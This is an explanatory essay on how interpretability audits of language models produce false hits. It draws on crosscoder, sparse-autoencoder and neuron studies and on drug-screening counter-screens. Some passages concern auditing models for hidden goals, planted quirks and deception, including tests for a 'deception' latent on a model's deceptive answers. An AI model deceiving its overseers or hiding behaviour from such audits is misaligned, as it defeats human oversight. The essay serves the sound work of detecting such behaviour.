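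In an audit, the likely result is a missed hit. If each training run has a 50% chance of producing a latent for a hidden goal, three independent dictionaries will all miss the goal one time in eight. Rare concepts are probably missed most often, since dictionaries trained on Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data recovered mostly the frequent ones.

Training several dictionaries does less to remove false hits, because absorption and hedging both follow from the loss and can recur in every run.

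### Dictionaries that compare two models

Auditors often want to know what further training added to a model. A *crosscoder* is a dictionary for making this comparison. It takes the activations of both models on the same text and gives each latent j a single strength fⱼ but two directions, one per model. For a base model and the chat model made from it, the reconstructions are

ĥ(base) = b(base) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(base)

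ĥ(chat) = b(chat) + Σⱼ fⱼ dⱼ(chat)

If a latent is useless for rebuilding the base model's activations, training should shrink its base direction to zero. Researchers therefore compare the lengths of the two directions:

score = ½ (1 + (‖d(chat)‖ − ‖d(base)‖) / max(‖d(chat)‖, ‖d(base)‖))

The score is 0.5 when the two directions have equal length and 1 when the base direction has zero length. Latents count as *chat-only* if they score at least 0.9, which means the base direction is at most a fifth as long as the chat direction. An audit for behaviour added by training would treat these latents as hits. For example, if one of them responded to false statements, the auditor might report that chat training had introduced a concept of falsehood.

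Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that many chat-only latents correspond to features that the base model has too. They trace the error to the L1 penalty, which for a crosscoder is

λ Σⱼ fⱼ (‖dⱼ(base)‖ + ‖dⱼ(chat)‖)

One way this penalty misleads is *complete shrinkage*, which affects features that are weaker in the base model. Suppose a feature has length 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, its strength f is 1, and λ is 0.4. Giving the base direction length x adds this much to the loss, counting squared error and penalty:

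(0.2 − x)² + 0.4x = 0.04 + x²

The minimum is at x = 0. The same calculation for the chat model gives a length of 0.8. The latent therefore gets a score of 1, as if the base model lacked the feature.

The other way is *latent decoupling*, in which the crosscoder uses separate latents for a feature that the models share. Suppose the feature has length 1 in both models. One shared latent of strength f has a penalty of λf(1 + 1) = 2λf. A base-only latent and a chat-only latent, each of strength f, have a penalty of λf(1 + 0) + λf(0 + 1), which is also 2λf. The reconstruction is the same too, so the loss doesn't favor the shared latent.

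Decoupling can even reduce the number of latents a dictionary needs. Suppose both models represent apologies in the same direction, but the base model does so in fiction and letters, and the chat model in letters and refusals. An accurate dictionary would need three latents, with a shared one for letters, a base-only one for fiction, and a chat-only one for refusals. A dictionary with two latents, one per model, achieves the same loss. Its chat-only latent would be active in refusals, where only the chat model represents apologies, but also in letters, where both models do.

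### The latent-scaling test

To detect both errors, Minder and colleagues test whether a chat-only latent helps to explain the base model's activations after all. They call the test *latent scaling*. For each latent, they find the multiplier β that best fits its chat direction to the base activations:

β(base) = the β that minimises Σ ‖β f(x) d(chat) − h(base, x)‖², summed over inputs x

They calculate β(chat) in the same way and take the ratio

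ν = β(base) / β(chat)

A ratio near 0 means the feature is specific to the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means it is equally present in the base and chat models. In the simple case where the latent is either on or off, β is the feature's strength multiplied by the share of the latent's active inputs on which the feature is present. If the feature is present at full strength on 80% of those inputs in the base model and on all of them in the chat model, ν is 0.8.

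Two variants of the test identify the cause. One checks whether the latent helps explain the error in the base reconstruction, as it does after complete shrinkage, when the feature is missing from that reconstruction. The other checks whether the latent helps explain the reconstruction itself, as it does after decoupling, when other latents have already rebuilt the feature.

The test needs no new dictionary, so an auditor with an existing crosscoder can apply it to each hit.

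### Changing the training objective

Minder and colleagues also trained crosscoders with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest latent activations in each batch of inputs and sets the rest to zero. BatchTopK has no penalty on the length of a direction, so it doesn't push a weak base direction towards zero. It also breaks the tie between one shared latent and two separate ones that had allowed decoupling, because the separate latents use two of the limited places instead of one.

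The team compared the two kinds of crosscoder on five pairs of models. Three pairs were a base model and its chat version. The other two were a model that had already been fine-tuned and a version of it trained further on medical text or on reasoning. A latent counted as false if it seemed exclusive to the later model but had a ratio ν above 0.6.

| Later model | L1: exclusive latents | L1: share false | BatchTopK: exclusive latents | BatchTopK: share false |
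|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, medical | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to test |
| Qwen 1.5B, reasoning | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to test |

With the L1 penalty, about half or more of the apparent hits were false in every pair. The share was highest for the two narrower kinds of training, which are closer to what an auditor looking for a planted behaviour would face.

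Minder and colleagues list a 0% false rate for BatchTopK on those last two pairs, but BatchTopK produced no exclusive latents there. The length score also missed some latents that the scaling test supports. In the medical comparison, 13 BatchTopK latents had ratios below 0.2, but none reached the length score of 0.9. In the Gemma chat comparison, 301 latents had ratios that low, so at least 167 of them were not among the 134 hits. An auditor could rank the latents by ν instead of the length score.

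BatchTopK may also favour shared features. A shared latent that reduces the error by 0.6 in each model has a total benefit of 1.2, so BatchTopK selects it over an exclusive latent that reduces the error by 1.0 in one model. When the team selected latents separately for each model to remove this preference, the crosscoder produced more chat-only latents, but decoupling increased and the number of genuine chat-only latents did not.

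These false rates depend on the scaling test being right, so Minder and colleagues checked it by intervention. They added sets of latents to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's remaining layers, and measured the gap between the output and the chat model's own. The gap should shrink if the latents capture what chat training changed. They took the 3,176 latents with the highest length scores in each crosscoder and compared the top and bottom halves. With BatchTopK, the top half closed 50% of the gap over the first nine tokens they scored, and the bottom half closed 6%. With L1, the top half did no better than the bottom half. When they ranked the L1 latents by the scaling test instead, the top half did nearly as well as BatchTopK's, which is good evidence that the test identifies latents that matter.

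Even the better crosscoder missed a lot of the change. Over full responses, the part of the chat activations that it did not reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than all its latents did together. A hidden behaviour could lie in that part, where no ranking of latents would find it. The tests also covered only the middle layers of fairly small models.

A crosscoder also can't distinguish a feature that training created from an existing one that the model now uses in different contexts. The L1 crosscoder for Gemma had 109 pairs of chat-only and base-only latents with almost the same direction, and about 60% of the pairs were active mainly in different contexts. These latents are false hits in a search for new concepts, but many could correctly indicate that training changed when the model uses an existing concept. An existing concept of deception that becomes active in new situations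 may matter to an auditor as much as a new concept.

The screens for emergent misalignment described earlier avoided shrinkage and decoupling by comparing average activations instead of the lengths of directions. Splitting, absorption and hedging could still affect their results.

### Doing without a dictionary

A more radical remedy is to screen the model's own neurons instead of dictionary features. This avoids the random seed and sparsity penalty used to train a dictionary, and every laboratory that studies the model gets the same neurons. Researchers turned to dictionaries because neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several studies from late 2026 dispute this.

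They concern neurons in the *MLP*, a part of each layer. Each neuron computes one number, multiplies a fixed vector by it, and adds the result to the *residual stream*, the running total that passes from layer to layer.

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, October 2026) reported preliminary audits of the open model Qwen3-32B. The audits treated each neuron's positive and negative activations separately. Roughly 90% had one main job, another 7% had two related jobs, and 2–4% were not yet understood. Many apparent mixtures arose because a neuron's original role broadened. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

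Cammarata warns that the percentages depend on how one treats weak activations and on what counts as one job. The percentages also don't measure how well a short label predicts a neuron's behaviour. The companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested this on another Qwen model. It found that a language model given only a neuron's description could predict with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would be active in a passage. But the test compared active passages with random text, which is fairly easy to rule out. Minder and colleagues used a harder test for their latents, comparing active passages with inactive ones on similar subjects.

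Tigges and colleagues also found that switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations raised the model's prediction loss by only 2.9%, which suggests that an auditor could ignore most neurons on any given token. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on loss to 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose about twentyfold. Larger models may therefore take more work to audit, even if they are sparser.

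*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In Llama 3.1 8B, one neuron added the name "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated prompts, one about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. The neuron's automatic label described only when it was active and didn't mention "John".

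Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or less of the cases they sampled. This doesn't rule out a neuron contributing one concept in one context and an unrelated concept in another, so a single label could still mislead. When they switched neurons off and moved their outputs to other layers, an output kept roughly the same meaning across most layers. Facts were also spread over many neurons, and making the model get a fact wrong usually meant changing many of them. An audit that ranks neurons one at a time could therefore miss a behaviour, for much the same reason as with split latents.

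Shone and Dunlap (2026) reported their most direct test for auditing in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They compared each neuron in a further-trained model with the same neuron in the original, without a crosscoder. The comparison helped auditors find hidden behaviours in models with planted quirks. Neurons also steered models about as well as trained methods. They were better than keyword search at detecting harmful text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

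These results don't show that the residual stream is easy to read. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects models to compress many features into overlapping directions there, but not in the MLP neurons. Minder and colleagues tested crosscoders on activations from the residual stream. If Linsefors is right, an auditor could use neurons to see what each layer adds, but would still need a dictionary, a probe or some other tool to read the accumulated total.

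## Counter-screens: tests that try to trigger a false hit

Artifacts reappear when a screen is rerun, so chemists use *counter-screens*, which are tests designed to trigger a suspected artifact and identify the hits it causes. To design one, they need to know what the artifact depends on, but not exactly how it works. The standard example is a problem that puzzled chemists until 2002.

### Compounds that clump

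Many hits from drug screens blocked unrelated proteins and stayed about as strong when their structure was changed, and attempts to turn them into drugs often failed. McGovern, Caselli and colleagues (2002), in *A Common Mechanism Underlying Promiscuous Inhibitors from Virtual and High-Throughput Screening*, studied 45 screening hits. Fifteen came from earlier work on targets as different as HIV RNA and prions, and all of these inhibited several unrelated enzymes. The other 30 came from a drug company's library, and 20 of them did the same. That rate isn't typical, because the team favoured compounds that had already been hits in several screens.

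The team tested two obvious explanations: that the compounds bonded permanently to the enzyme, and that they unfolded it. Diluting the mixture restored the enzyme's activity, which would not happen if the bond were permanent. If the compounds unfolded the enzyme, urea should have made them more potent, since it also unfolds proteins, but it either had no effect or made them weaker.

When the team used ten times as much enzyme, the compounds became between 4 and more than 50 times less potent, while the potency of an ordinary inhibitor tested alongside them didn't change. This was a clue because the mixtures contained roughly 10,000 molecules of compound for every molecule of enzyme, so the extra enzyme should have made no difference.

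McGovern and colleagues concluded that the molecules were clumping into particles, now called *colloidal aggregates*, which trap the enzyme. There are far fewer particles than molecules, so a little extra enzyme is more than they can trap. Light scattering and electron microscopy showed particles 30 to 400 nanometres across, compared with 6.5 nanometres for one of the enzymes. The team also used a dialysis membrane, which lets single molecules through but holds back large particles. As expected, the ordinary inhibitor washed out and the suspect molecules stayed behind.

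The team didn't know how the particles disabled an enzyme. *Promiscuous aggregate-based inhibitors promote enzyme unfolding* (2009) later found that an enzyme bound to an aggregate was more exposed to water in all ten reliably measured fragments, a sign of partial unfolding. By then chemists had a test that didn't depend on knowing the mechanism. Detergent breaks up aggregates, so a compound that stops working when someone adds a little detergent was probably aggregating.

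Testing the compound in cells is no substitute, because aggregates can also affect signalling there, as Hu and colleagues note.

### The β-lactamase screen

*A high-throughput screen for aggregation-based inhibition in a large compound library* (2007) applied the detergent test to an entire library of 70,563 compounds, each at seven or more concentrations. The target was β-lactamase, an enzyme that bacteria use to destroy penicillin and related antibiotics. The researchers found 1,274 inhibitors, and detergent clearly reduced the effect of 1,204 of them, or 95%.

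That left 70 compounds. *Comprehensive mechanistic analysis of hits from high-throughput and docking screens against beta-lactamase* (2008) used mass spectrometry, further counter-screens and crystallography to find out how they worked:

| Explanation of the hit | Compounds |
|---|---|
| Aggregation, exposed by detergent | 1,204 |
| β-lactams, which bond to the enzyme | 25 |
| Indiscriminate bonding to proteins | 12 |
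| Aggregation after all, or a result that didn't repeat | 33 |
| Specific, reversible inhibition | 0 |

The 25 β-lactams, which belong to the same chemical family as penicillin, were true hits of a kind chemists already knew. If they count as true, the detergent test raised precision from 2% (25 of 1,274) to 36% (25 of 70). The test removed 96% of the false hits, but there had been so many that most of the remaining hits were still false. For a chemist who wanted a new reversible inhibitor, precision was zero both before and after the test.

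The library did contain such inhibitors. The researchers used *docking*, in which a program fits models of compounds into the target's three-dimensional structure, to choose 16 compounds from the same library. They tested these at higher concentrations. Two were modest inhibitors, and X-ray structures showed them bound to the enzyme as predicted. Chemists then made related compounds, which improved the affinity to 8 micromolar, still weak for a drug. The original screen had therefore produced more than 1,200 false hits and missed at least two true ones. A counter-screen could not have recovered those two, because counter-screens only remove candidates.

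Counter-screens can also remove true hits. The 2007 team bought fresh samples of 31 compounds and retested them individually, which confirmed the classification of 29. The same error rate among the 1,204 discarded compounds would mean about 78 mistakes, more than the 70 compounds that survived. The sample is too small to take that number literally, but it is a reason to retest some of the discarded hits as well as the survivors.

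A different assay may need a different counter-screen. *Identification of Novel Trypanosoma cruzi Proteasome Inhibitors* describes a search for compounds that block the protein-recycling machinery of the parasite behind Chagas disease. The signal was light from luciferase, the enzyme that makes fireflies glow. Detergent would not help against a compound that blocks luciferase directly. Of 18,098 compounds, 372 reduced the signal by at least 30%, and the researchers suspected that some of these were interfering with luciferase. They repeated the assay and added a counter-screen for this interference, which left 180 compounds. Some of the other 192 may have been dropped because their first result did not repeat.

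### What to vary and what to hold fixed

Every hit has a claimed cause and possible rival causes. A counter-screen changes either the claimed cause or a rival while holding the other fixed.

| Change to the experiment | If the claim is right | If the artifact explains the hit |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the rival cause, for example by adding detergent | The effect remains | The effect disappears |
| Remove the claimed cause, for example by leaving out the target protein | The effect disappears | The effect remains |

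This reasoning fails if the change affects both causes. Detergent that damaged the enzyme, for example, would make every test hard to interpret. McGovern and colleagues therefore tested an ordinary inhibitor alongside the suspected aggregators. If the ordinary inhibitor had also lost potency when they added more enzyme, the test would have been useless for identifying aggregators.

Counter-screen results are often a matter of degree. *Screening the Pathogen Box* reports two tests for aggregation on inhibitors of cruzain, an enzyme from the same parasite. One test increased the amount of detergent. The other mixed the compound with albumin, a blood protein, before adding the enzyme, so that any aggregates would already be full of protein. One compound lost some of its effect when the detergent was ten times stronger but none after mixing with albumin. The team reasonably judged that the results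 overall did not suggest aggregation, but another laboratory might have dropped the compound. Setting a cut-off in advance avoids this kind of disagreement. The proteasome team did this and kept compounds that gave less than 45% inhibition in the luciferase counter-screen. That cut-off is fairly generous because a compound could interfere noticeably with luciferase and still pass.

### Injecting words into text

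Ma and colleagues apply the same logic to "reasoning" latents, testing whether vocabulary rather than reasoning activates them. An earlier version of their paper, *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* (2026), describes the procedure in detail.

The screen itself was conventional. The team took 1,000 reasoning texts, such as worked solutions to mathematics problems, and 1,000 pieces of general web text, and cut them into passages of 64 tokens. For each latent they recorded the highest activation in each passage and calculated Cohen's d:

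d = (mean on reasoning text − mean on web text) / s

where s is the standard deviation within the two groups, pooled. They kept the 100 latents with the highest d. The average d of these latents ranged from 0.68 to 1.04 across the main experiments, which researchers usually call a medium to large effect.

An effect of this size still leaves a lot of overlap between activations on reasoning text and on web text. In one experiment, the team instead ranked latents by how often a reasoning passage activated them more strongly than a web passage did. For the top 100, this happened 67% of the time on average, compared with 50% by chance. Most of these latents were therefore weak indicators of reasoning even before the counter-screen.

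For the counter-screen, the researchers found the tokens on which each latent was most active and inserted three of them into web passages. They put the tokens at the start, scattered them through the passage, or replaced existing words with them. In other versions, they inserted short phrases, or tokens along with the words that usually precede them. These changes don't turn a web passage into reasoning, so a true reasoning latent should stay inactive. The researchers calculated d again, this time between the altered and unaltered passages, and classified each latent by the insertion method that had the strongest effect on it.

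The share of latents that responded, given earlier as 45% to 90%, comes from the 14 main combinations of model, layer and dataset. Across all 22 configurations, which include older models and other ways of ranking the latents, it runs from 43% to 96%. The figures also count weak effects, with d as low as 0.2. Counting only large effects, with d of at least 0.8, gives a less uniform picture:

| Model | Latents with any effect | Latents with a large effect |
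|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

A few words are often enough to strongly activate a "reasoning" latent in the Gemma 3 models, but rarely in the Gemma 2 models. Some of the weak effects may be due to chance, because a latent counted if any one of several insertion methods worked.

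### Counterexamples from a language model

Some latents did not respond to injected tokens. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each of the 14 main combinations, 248 in all, and had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, look for counterexamples. It received the latent's favourite tokens and several passages that activated it, and proposed a hypothesis about what the latent responds to. It then wrote two kinds of test:

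- Text without reasoning that fits the hypothesis. This counted as a false positive if it activated the latent at more than half of the highest level seen on the original reasoning passages.
- Paraphrases of those passages that keep the reasoning but change the wording. These counted as false negatives if the activation stayed below 5% of that highest level.

The first kind of example keeps the rival cause and removes the reasoning, and the second does the reverse. The search ran for up to ten rounds and stopped early if it found three examples of each kind.

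Gemini classified all 248 latents as responding to something other than reasoning, 236 of them with high confidence. Many responded to phrases that announce a plan, such as "Let's break down", or to the formal openings of textbook problems, such as "We are given". The paper illustrates the first kind of test with a complaint about a noisy coffee machine, written in the chatty style of a model working through a problem.

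### Why sparsity favours a surface cue

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect this result. Suppose reasoning text always contains a stable cue, such as the word "wait", while everything else about the reasoning varies from one passage to the next. They write the activation as

h = a v₁ + b g

where v₁ is the direction of the cue and a is its strength. The vector g is a random mixture of k − 1 other directions, scaled so that its average squared length is 1, and b is the strength of this variable part. The dictionary is ideal, with one latent for each of the k directions, all at right angles.

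With an L1 penalty of weight λ, the code with the lowest loss moves every entry towards zero by λ/2, and sets it to zero if it was smaller than that to begin with. The cue therefore keeps a strength of a − λ/2, provided a is larger than λ/2. The theorem concerns the variable part. The expected squared length that survives is at most

b² × 2φ(u) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

where φ(u) is the height of the standard bell curve at u. This shrinks exponentially as k grows.

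For example, let a and b both be 1 and λ be 0.4, so that any entry below 0.2 disappears. The cue falls from 1 to 0.8 and keeps 64% of its squared length. If the variable part is spread over four directions, each entry is typically about 0.5, and roughly half of the squared length survives. If it is spread over 100 directions, each entry is typically about 0.1 and most disappear. Only about 1% of the squared length then survives, so the code contains almost nothing except the cue, even though the reasoning is as strong as before.

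A TopK dictionary has the same weakness. If it can keep only a few entries, it can record only a small share of something spread evenly over many directions.

The dictionary loses most of the information even though it contains all the right directions. Unlike absorption, this loss doesn't depend on one concept being nested inside another.

However, the theorem assumes that reasoning passages have only the cue in common. If the model also had a stable direction for reasoning itself, the penalty would preserve it as well as it preserves "wait". The theorem shows how the penalty can favor a cue if reasoning is spread thinly over many directions, but it provides no evidence that reasoning is spread that way. It also assumes a fixed dictionary, whereas a real dictionary learns its directions and might learn one for each common style of reasoning. Ma and colleagues fairly describe the model as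 simplified and its value as motivational.

### Would a good latent pass?

McGovern and colleagues could trust their tests because an ordinary inhibitor passed them. The equivalent control for the injection test would be a latent with an undisputed meaning, but many such latents would probably fail. For example, the tokens that most strongly activate a latent for French text are French words, so inserting three of them into an English passage would very likely activate it. The test would then classify the latent as driven by tokens, even though it isn't a false hit.

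Injection shows that certain words are enough to activate a latent. This counts against the latent only if words alone should not be enough, as is claimed for reasoning. Even then, researchers need to know how often acceptable latents respond to the same test. If 80% of the latents for French, legal writing or computer code also responded to the tokens most associated with them, a result of 45% to 90% for "reasoning" latents would be unremarkable.

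Inserting unrelated words would be another useful control, since the comparison was with unaltered text. Any three loose words make a passage a little odd, and a latent might respond to that oddness. In one of the experiments, putting the tokens at the start was the most effective method for about 70% of latents. A language model processes each token in the context of earlier ones, so "Wait", "But" and "Let" at the start could be a reasonable sign that a train of thought is coming. A latent that represented this expectation would be correctly active.

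The counterexample stage has a similar problem, because a few failures are enough to end the search for false negatives. A latent that responds to 90% of relevant texts would still miss about three paraphrases in every 30, which is enough. Gemini also both wrote the counterexamples and made the final classification. The result of zero out of 248 would be much more convincing if some latents with undisputed meanings had passed the same process.

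The definition of a reasoning latent may also be too strict. Ma and colleagues deliberately require that a latent not respond to tone, vocabulary or style at all. They acknowledge that a latent could respond partly to a cue and partly to reasoning, or that many latents could represent reasoning together. Some latents might also represent only one kind of reasoning, such as checking an earlier step, and would fail a test for reasoning in general.

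According to the abstract, steering with these latents had minimal effects on benchmarks. But steering with one latent cut the score on a set of difficult science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. Each question has four possible answers, so random guessing would give a score of about 25%, and the steering may simply have garbled the model's answers.

Despite these objections, a high d is clearly poor evidence that a latent represents reasoning, and the injection results for Gemma 3 make vocabulary the likelier explanation for many of the top latents. The objections apply to the stronger conclusion that these models have no reasoning latents, which the paper does not draw.

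### Testing the label

A label is also a claim about what a latent responds to, so counter-screens can test it. The usual scoring methods test whether a label predicts where the latent is active, and the result depends heavily on which inactive texts they include.

Suppose a latent is active only on financial fraud, but its label is "dishonesty". A scorer uses the label to predict which of 100 passages activate the latent. If 50 are about fraud and 50 are random web passages, one of them about a cheating spouse, the scorer marks the fraud passages and the cheating-spouse passage as active. It is right 99 times out of 100, so the label looks accurate. If the random passages are replaced with ones about cheating spouses, forged passports and plagiarised essays, the scorer marks all 100 as active and is right only 50 times, which shows that the label is too broad.

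Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, found that automatic labels tend to be too broad and often overlook latents with more than one meaning. To address this, they test each label against sentences that don't activate the latent but closely resemble ones that do. They also break each label into components and revise it over several rounds, which improved the labels.

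A label can also be too broad for its latent, because the explainer never sees similar texts that fail to activate the latent. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. For each latent, they gave GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activated it and asked for ten new ones with the same properties. The latent's sensitivity is the share of new passages that activate it. This test keeps the claimed cause fixed and varies the wording, as the paraphrases did for "reasoning" latents.

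Of 10,000 latents sampled from a dictionary of a million for Gemma 2 2B, 2,061 were active often enough and reliably enough to test. Most did well. But among the 1,347 with a label score of at least 0.9, 82 responded to no more than half of the new passages that fit their labels, and 23 to no more than a fifth.

With only ten passages per latent, a latent that really responds to 70% of similar texts has a 15% chance of scoring 0.5 or lower, so some of the 82 are probably better than their scores indicate. Bad luck is a much less likely explanation for the 23.

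The new passages might have been poor imitations, so Tian and colleagues asked people to judge 102 passages without knowing where they came from. Some were real activating passages, some were written for a different latent, and the rest were new passages that had failed to activate the latent in question. The judges rated 79% of the failed passages as indistinguishable from the latent's own examples, close to the 83% for real activating passages. They rated every passage written for a different latent as unrelated or only weakly related. These controls make the result easier to trust than that of the search for counterexamples to "reasoning" latents.

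Sensitivity was lower on average in larger dictionaries across seven designs. This is a problem for a safety screen, which needs a large dictionary to have any chance of containing a latent for a rare behaviour. The failure rate for such latents may also be higher than the measured 6% (82 of 1,347), because the test excluded rarely active latents.

### Counter-screens for a "deception" latent

Suppose a screen returns a latent labelled "deception", and an auditor wants to claim that it is active when the model is deceiving someone. The tests below are inferred from the experiments in this section and earlier ones. The auditor should also run each test on a few latents with undisputed meanings, adapting the texts to those meanings, to find out how often a good latent fails. People who don't know the results should check that each text shows what it is meant to show.

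- Insert the latent's favourite words, such as "secret" or "pretend", into honest answers, and insert unrelated words into the same answers for comparison. If only the favourite words activate the latent, it probably responds to vocabulary.
- Have the model write an honest summary of a fraud trial. A latent that is as active here as on real deception responds to the topic.
- Reword the model's deceptive answers, keeping the false claim and the reason for making it. A deception latent should stay active.
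- Change the instructions so that the honest answer is the disobedient one, as von Klinski and colleagues did with their brackets. A latent that switches to the honest answers is tracking disobedience.
- Match the honest and deceptive answers for length. If the difference in activation disappears, the latent was probably responding to position in the text.
- Collect false statements that the model makes by mistake. A latent that is equally active on these responds to falsehood or doubt, whether or not the model is trying to mislead anyone. This test is the hardest to build, because the auditor has to know what the model treats as true.

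## Orthogonal tests: checking a hit by a different method

An *orthogonal test* checks the same claim by a method that doesn't share the first method's sources of error, so whatever produced a false hit the first time is unlikely to do so again. Unlike a counter-screen, it can expose an artifact that nobody suspected.

The two tests' errors must be independent, meaning that among candidates that lack the property, those that passed the first test are no more likely to pass the second than those that failed it. Two tests can look very different and still not meet this condition, as happened with a compound called PTC124.

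### A drug found by firefly light

Some genetic diseases come from a *premature stop codon*, a mutation that makes cells stop building a protein too early. PTC Therapeutics wanted a drug that would make cells read through this codon and finish the protein. According to *Pharmaceuticals Promoting Premature Termination Codon Readthrough*, the company tested about 800,000 compounds, both in living cells and in a cell-free mixture. Both tests used the gene for firefly luciferase with a premature stop codon inserted, so more read-through would produce more light. The search led to PTC124, later named ataluren.

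A compound that works both in cells and outside them may seem doubly confirmed. But both signals came from firefly luciferase, and Auld, Thorne and colleagues (2009), in *Mechanism of PTC124 activity in cell-based luciferase assays of nonsense codon suppression*, argued that PTC124 acts on that enzyme directly. It is a potent luciferase inhibitor, which makes it an odd candidate for increasing the light. They explained the increase as follows:

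1. Stop codons leak a little, so even untreated cells make a small amount of complete luciferase.
2. PTC124 binds to this luciferase and protects it from breakdown, so the enzyme accumulates over the hours of the experiment.
3. To take the reading, the experimenter adds a large excess of the enzyme's normal fuel, which pushes PTC124 off.
4. The accumulated enzyme is now free to work, and it gives more light than usual.

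The team tested PTC124, ten close relatives and two unrelated luciferase inhibitors. The more strongly a compound inhibited the purified enzyme, the more potent it appeared in the read-through assay (r² = 0.85). The team then replaced the firefly enzyme with an unrelated luciferase from the marine animal *Renilla*. PTC124 no longer had any effect, although two antibiotics known to cause read-through still did. A compound that inhibits the *Renilla* enzyme also seemed to cause read-through in the *Renilla* assay, so the apparent drug effect depended on whether the compound could bind the enzyme used in the assay.

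Optimisation had probably made the artifact stronger. PTC124 inhibited luciferase around 20 times as strongly as the best related compounds from an ordinary library. Auld and colleagues attribute this to chemists having made thousands of variants and judged them by their firefly luciferase signal. A team that refines a latent's direction to raise its score on the original screen could strengthen an artifact in the same way.

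McElroy, Nomura and colleagues (2013), in *A Lack of Premature Termination Codon Read-Through Efficacy of PTC124 (Ataluren)*, compared PTC124 with one of the antibiotics, G418, across a wider range of assays. The figures are the highest signals, with untreated cells at 100%:

| What the cells were making | G418 | PTC124 |
|---|---|---|
| Firefly luciferase with a premature stop | 14,800% | 174% |
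| Firefly luciferase without one | no increase | 185% |
| β-galactosidase, another enzyme, with a premature stop | 704% | no effect |
| Collagen VII with either of two disease mutations | 646% and 464% | no effect |
| Keratin with 12 versions of the stop signal | increase in all 12 | no effect |

The second row is the strongest evidence against read-through by PTC124, because the light rose just as much when there was no premature stop to read through. The G418 results show that each assay could detect read-through, which makes the negative results informative. The β-galactosidase assay needed more G418 than the firefly assay to respond, so it might have missed a weak drug. The team therefore added a *Renilla* assay that was about as sensitive as the firefly one, and PTC124 had no effect there either.

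### The reply, and the drug today

Roy, Friesen and colleagues (2016) called the luciferase explanation "spurious" in *Ataluren stimulates ribosomal selection of near-cognate tRNAs to promote nonsense suppression*. Twelve of the 16 authors had financial ties to PTC Therapeutics, nine of them as employees, but some of the evidence is strong. Ataluren raised the signal from a third luciferase, NanoLuc, ninefold when the gene had a premature stop and not at all when it didn't. In yeast, ataluren increased the amount of complete His3, a protein the team detected with antibodies instead of light, without making it last longer. Stabilisation can't easily explain either result.

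Other parts of the reply are weaker. The team used mass spectrometry to identify which amino acids the cells had inserted at the stop codon, and in yeast the pattern with ataluren closely resembled the background pattern without it. Either real read-through or a compound that merely protected the background protein from breakdown could produce this result. The experiment again used firefly luciferase. Roy and colleagues also report that neither they nor another group could reproduce the effect on luciferase activity, although McElroy and colleagues had reproduced it.

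Later work supports a real effect. The 2021 review *Ataluren* describes an assay built only from purified parts of the protein-making machinery, in which ataluren-like compounds caused read-through by acting directly on that machinery. *Ataluren binds to multiple protein synthesis apparatus sites* (2022) reports that the drug competes with the factors that normally end protein synthesis. Most plausibly, ataluren causes some read-through, at least under some conditions, and also inflates the firefly signal, a possibility Auld and colleagues had allowed for. Finding an artifact removes one piece of evidence for a claim without showing that the claim is false.

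Whether the drug helps patients is a separate question, and regulators have mostly been unconvinced. The European Commission conditionally authorised it in 2014 for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a fatal muscle-wasting disease. In March 2025 the Commission declined to renew the authorisation because studies had not confirmed the drug's effectiveness, according to the European Medicines Agency's page on *Translarna*, the drug's brand name. PTC Therapeutics (2025) said that individual EU countries could still allow its use. In the United States, PTC Therapeutics (2026) withdrew its application in February 2026, after the regulator indicated that the data were unlikely to show substantial evidence of effectiveness. Muscular Dystrophy UK, a charity, lists the drug as available on the National Health Service in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. The Scottish Medicines Consortium (2026) decided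 in June 2026 not to recommend it.

### What independence is worth

In the earlier example of a million latents, the first test left 80 true hits and 9,999 false ones. Suppose a second test passes 80% of true hits and 5% of false ones.

- If the errors are independent, 64 true hits and about 500 false ones survive. Precision rises from 0.8% to about 11%.
- If half of the false hits come from an artifact that also passes the second test, those 5,000 all survive, along with about 250 of the others. Precision is 64 / 5,314, or about 1.2%.

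In general, if a share c of the false hits has an artifact that passes both tests, then

precision = 64 / (64 + 9,999 × (c + 0.05 × (1 − c)))

| Share of false hits with the shared artifact | Precision after the second test |
|---|---|
| 0% | 11.3% |
| 1% | 9.7% |
| 10% | 4.2% |
| 50% | 1.2% |

A stricter second test can't make up for a shared artifact. In the 50% case, cutting the second test's false-positive rate from 5% to 0.1% raises precision only from 1.2% to 1.3%. Adding a third test with the same weakness instead lowers precision to 1.0%, because that test rejects a fifth of the remaining true hits and passes every artifact. A third test that doesn't share the artifact, with the same 80% true-positive rate and 5% false-positive rate, raises precision to 16%.

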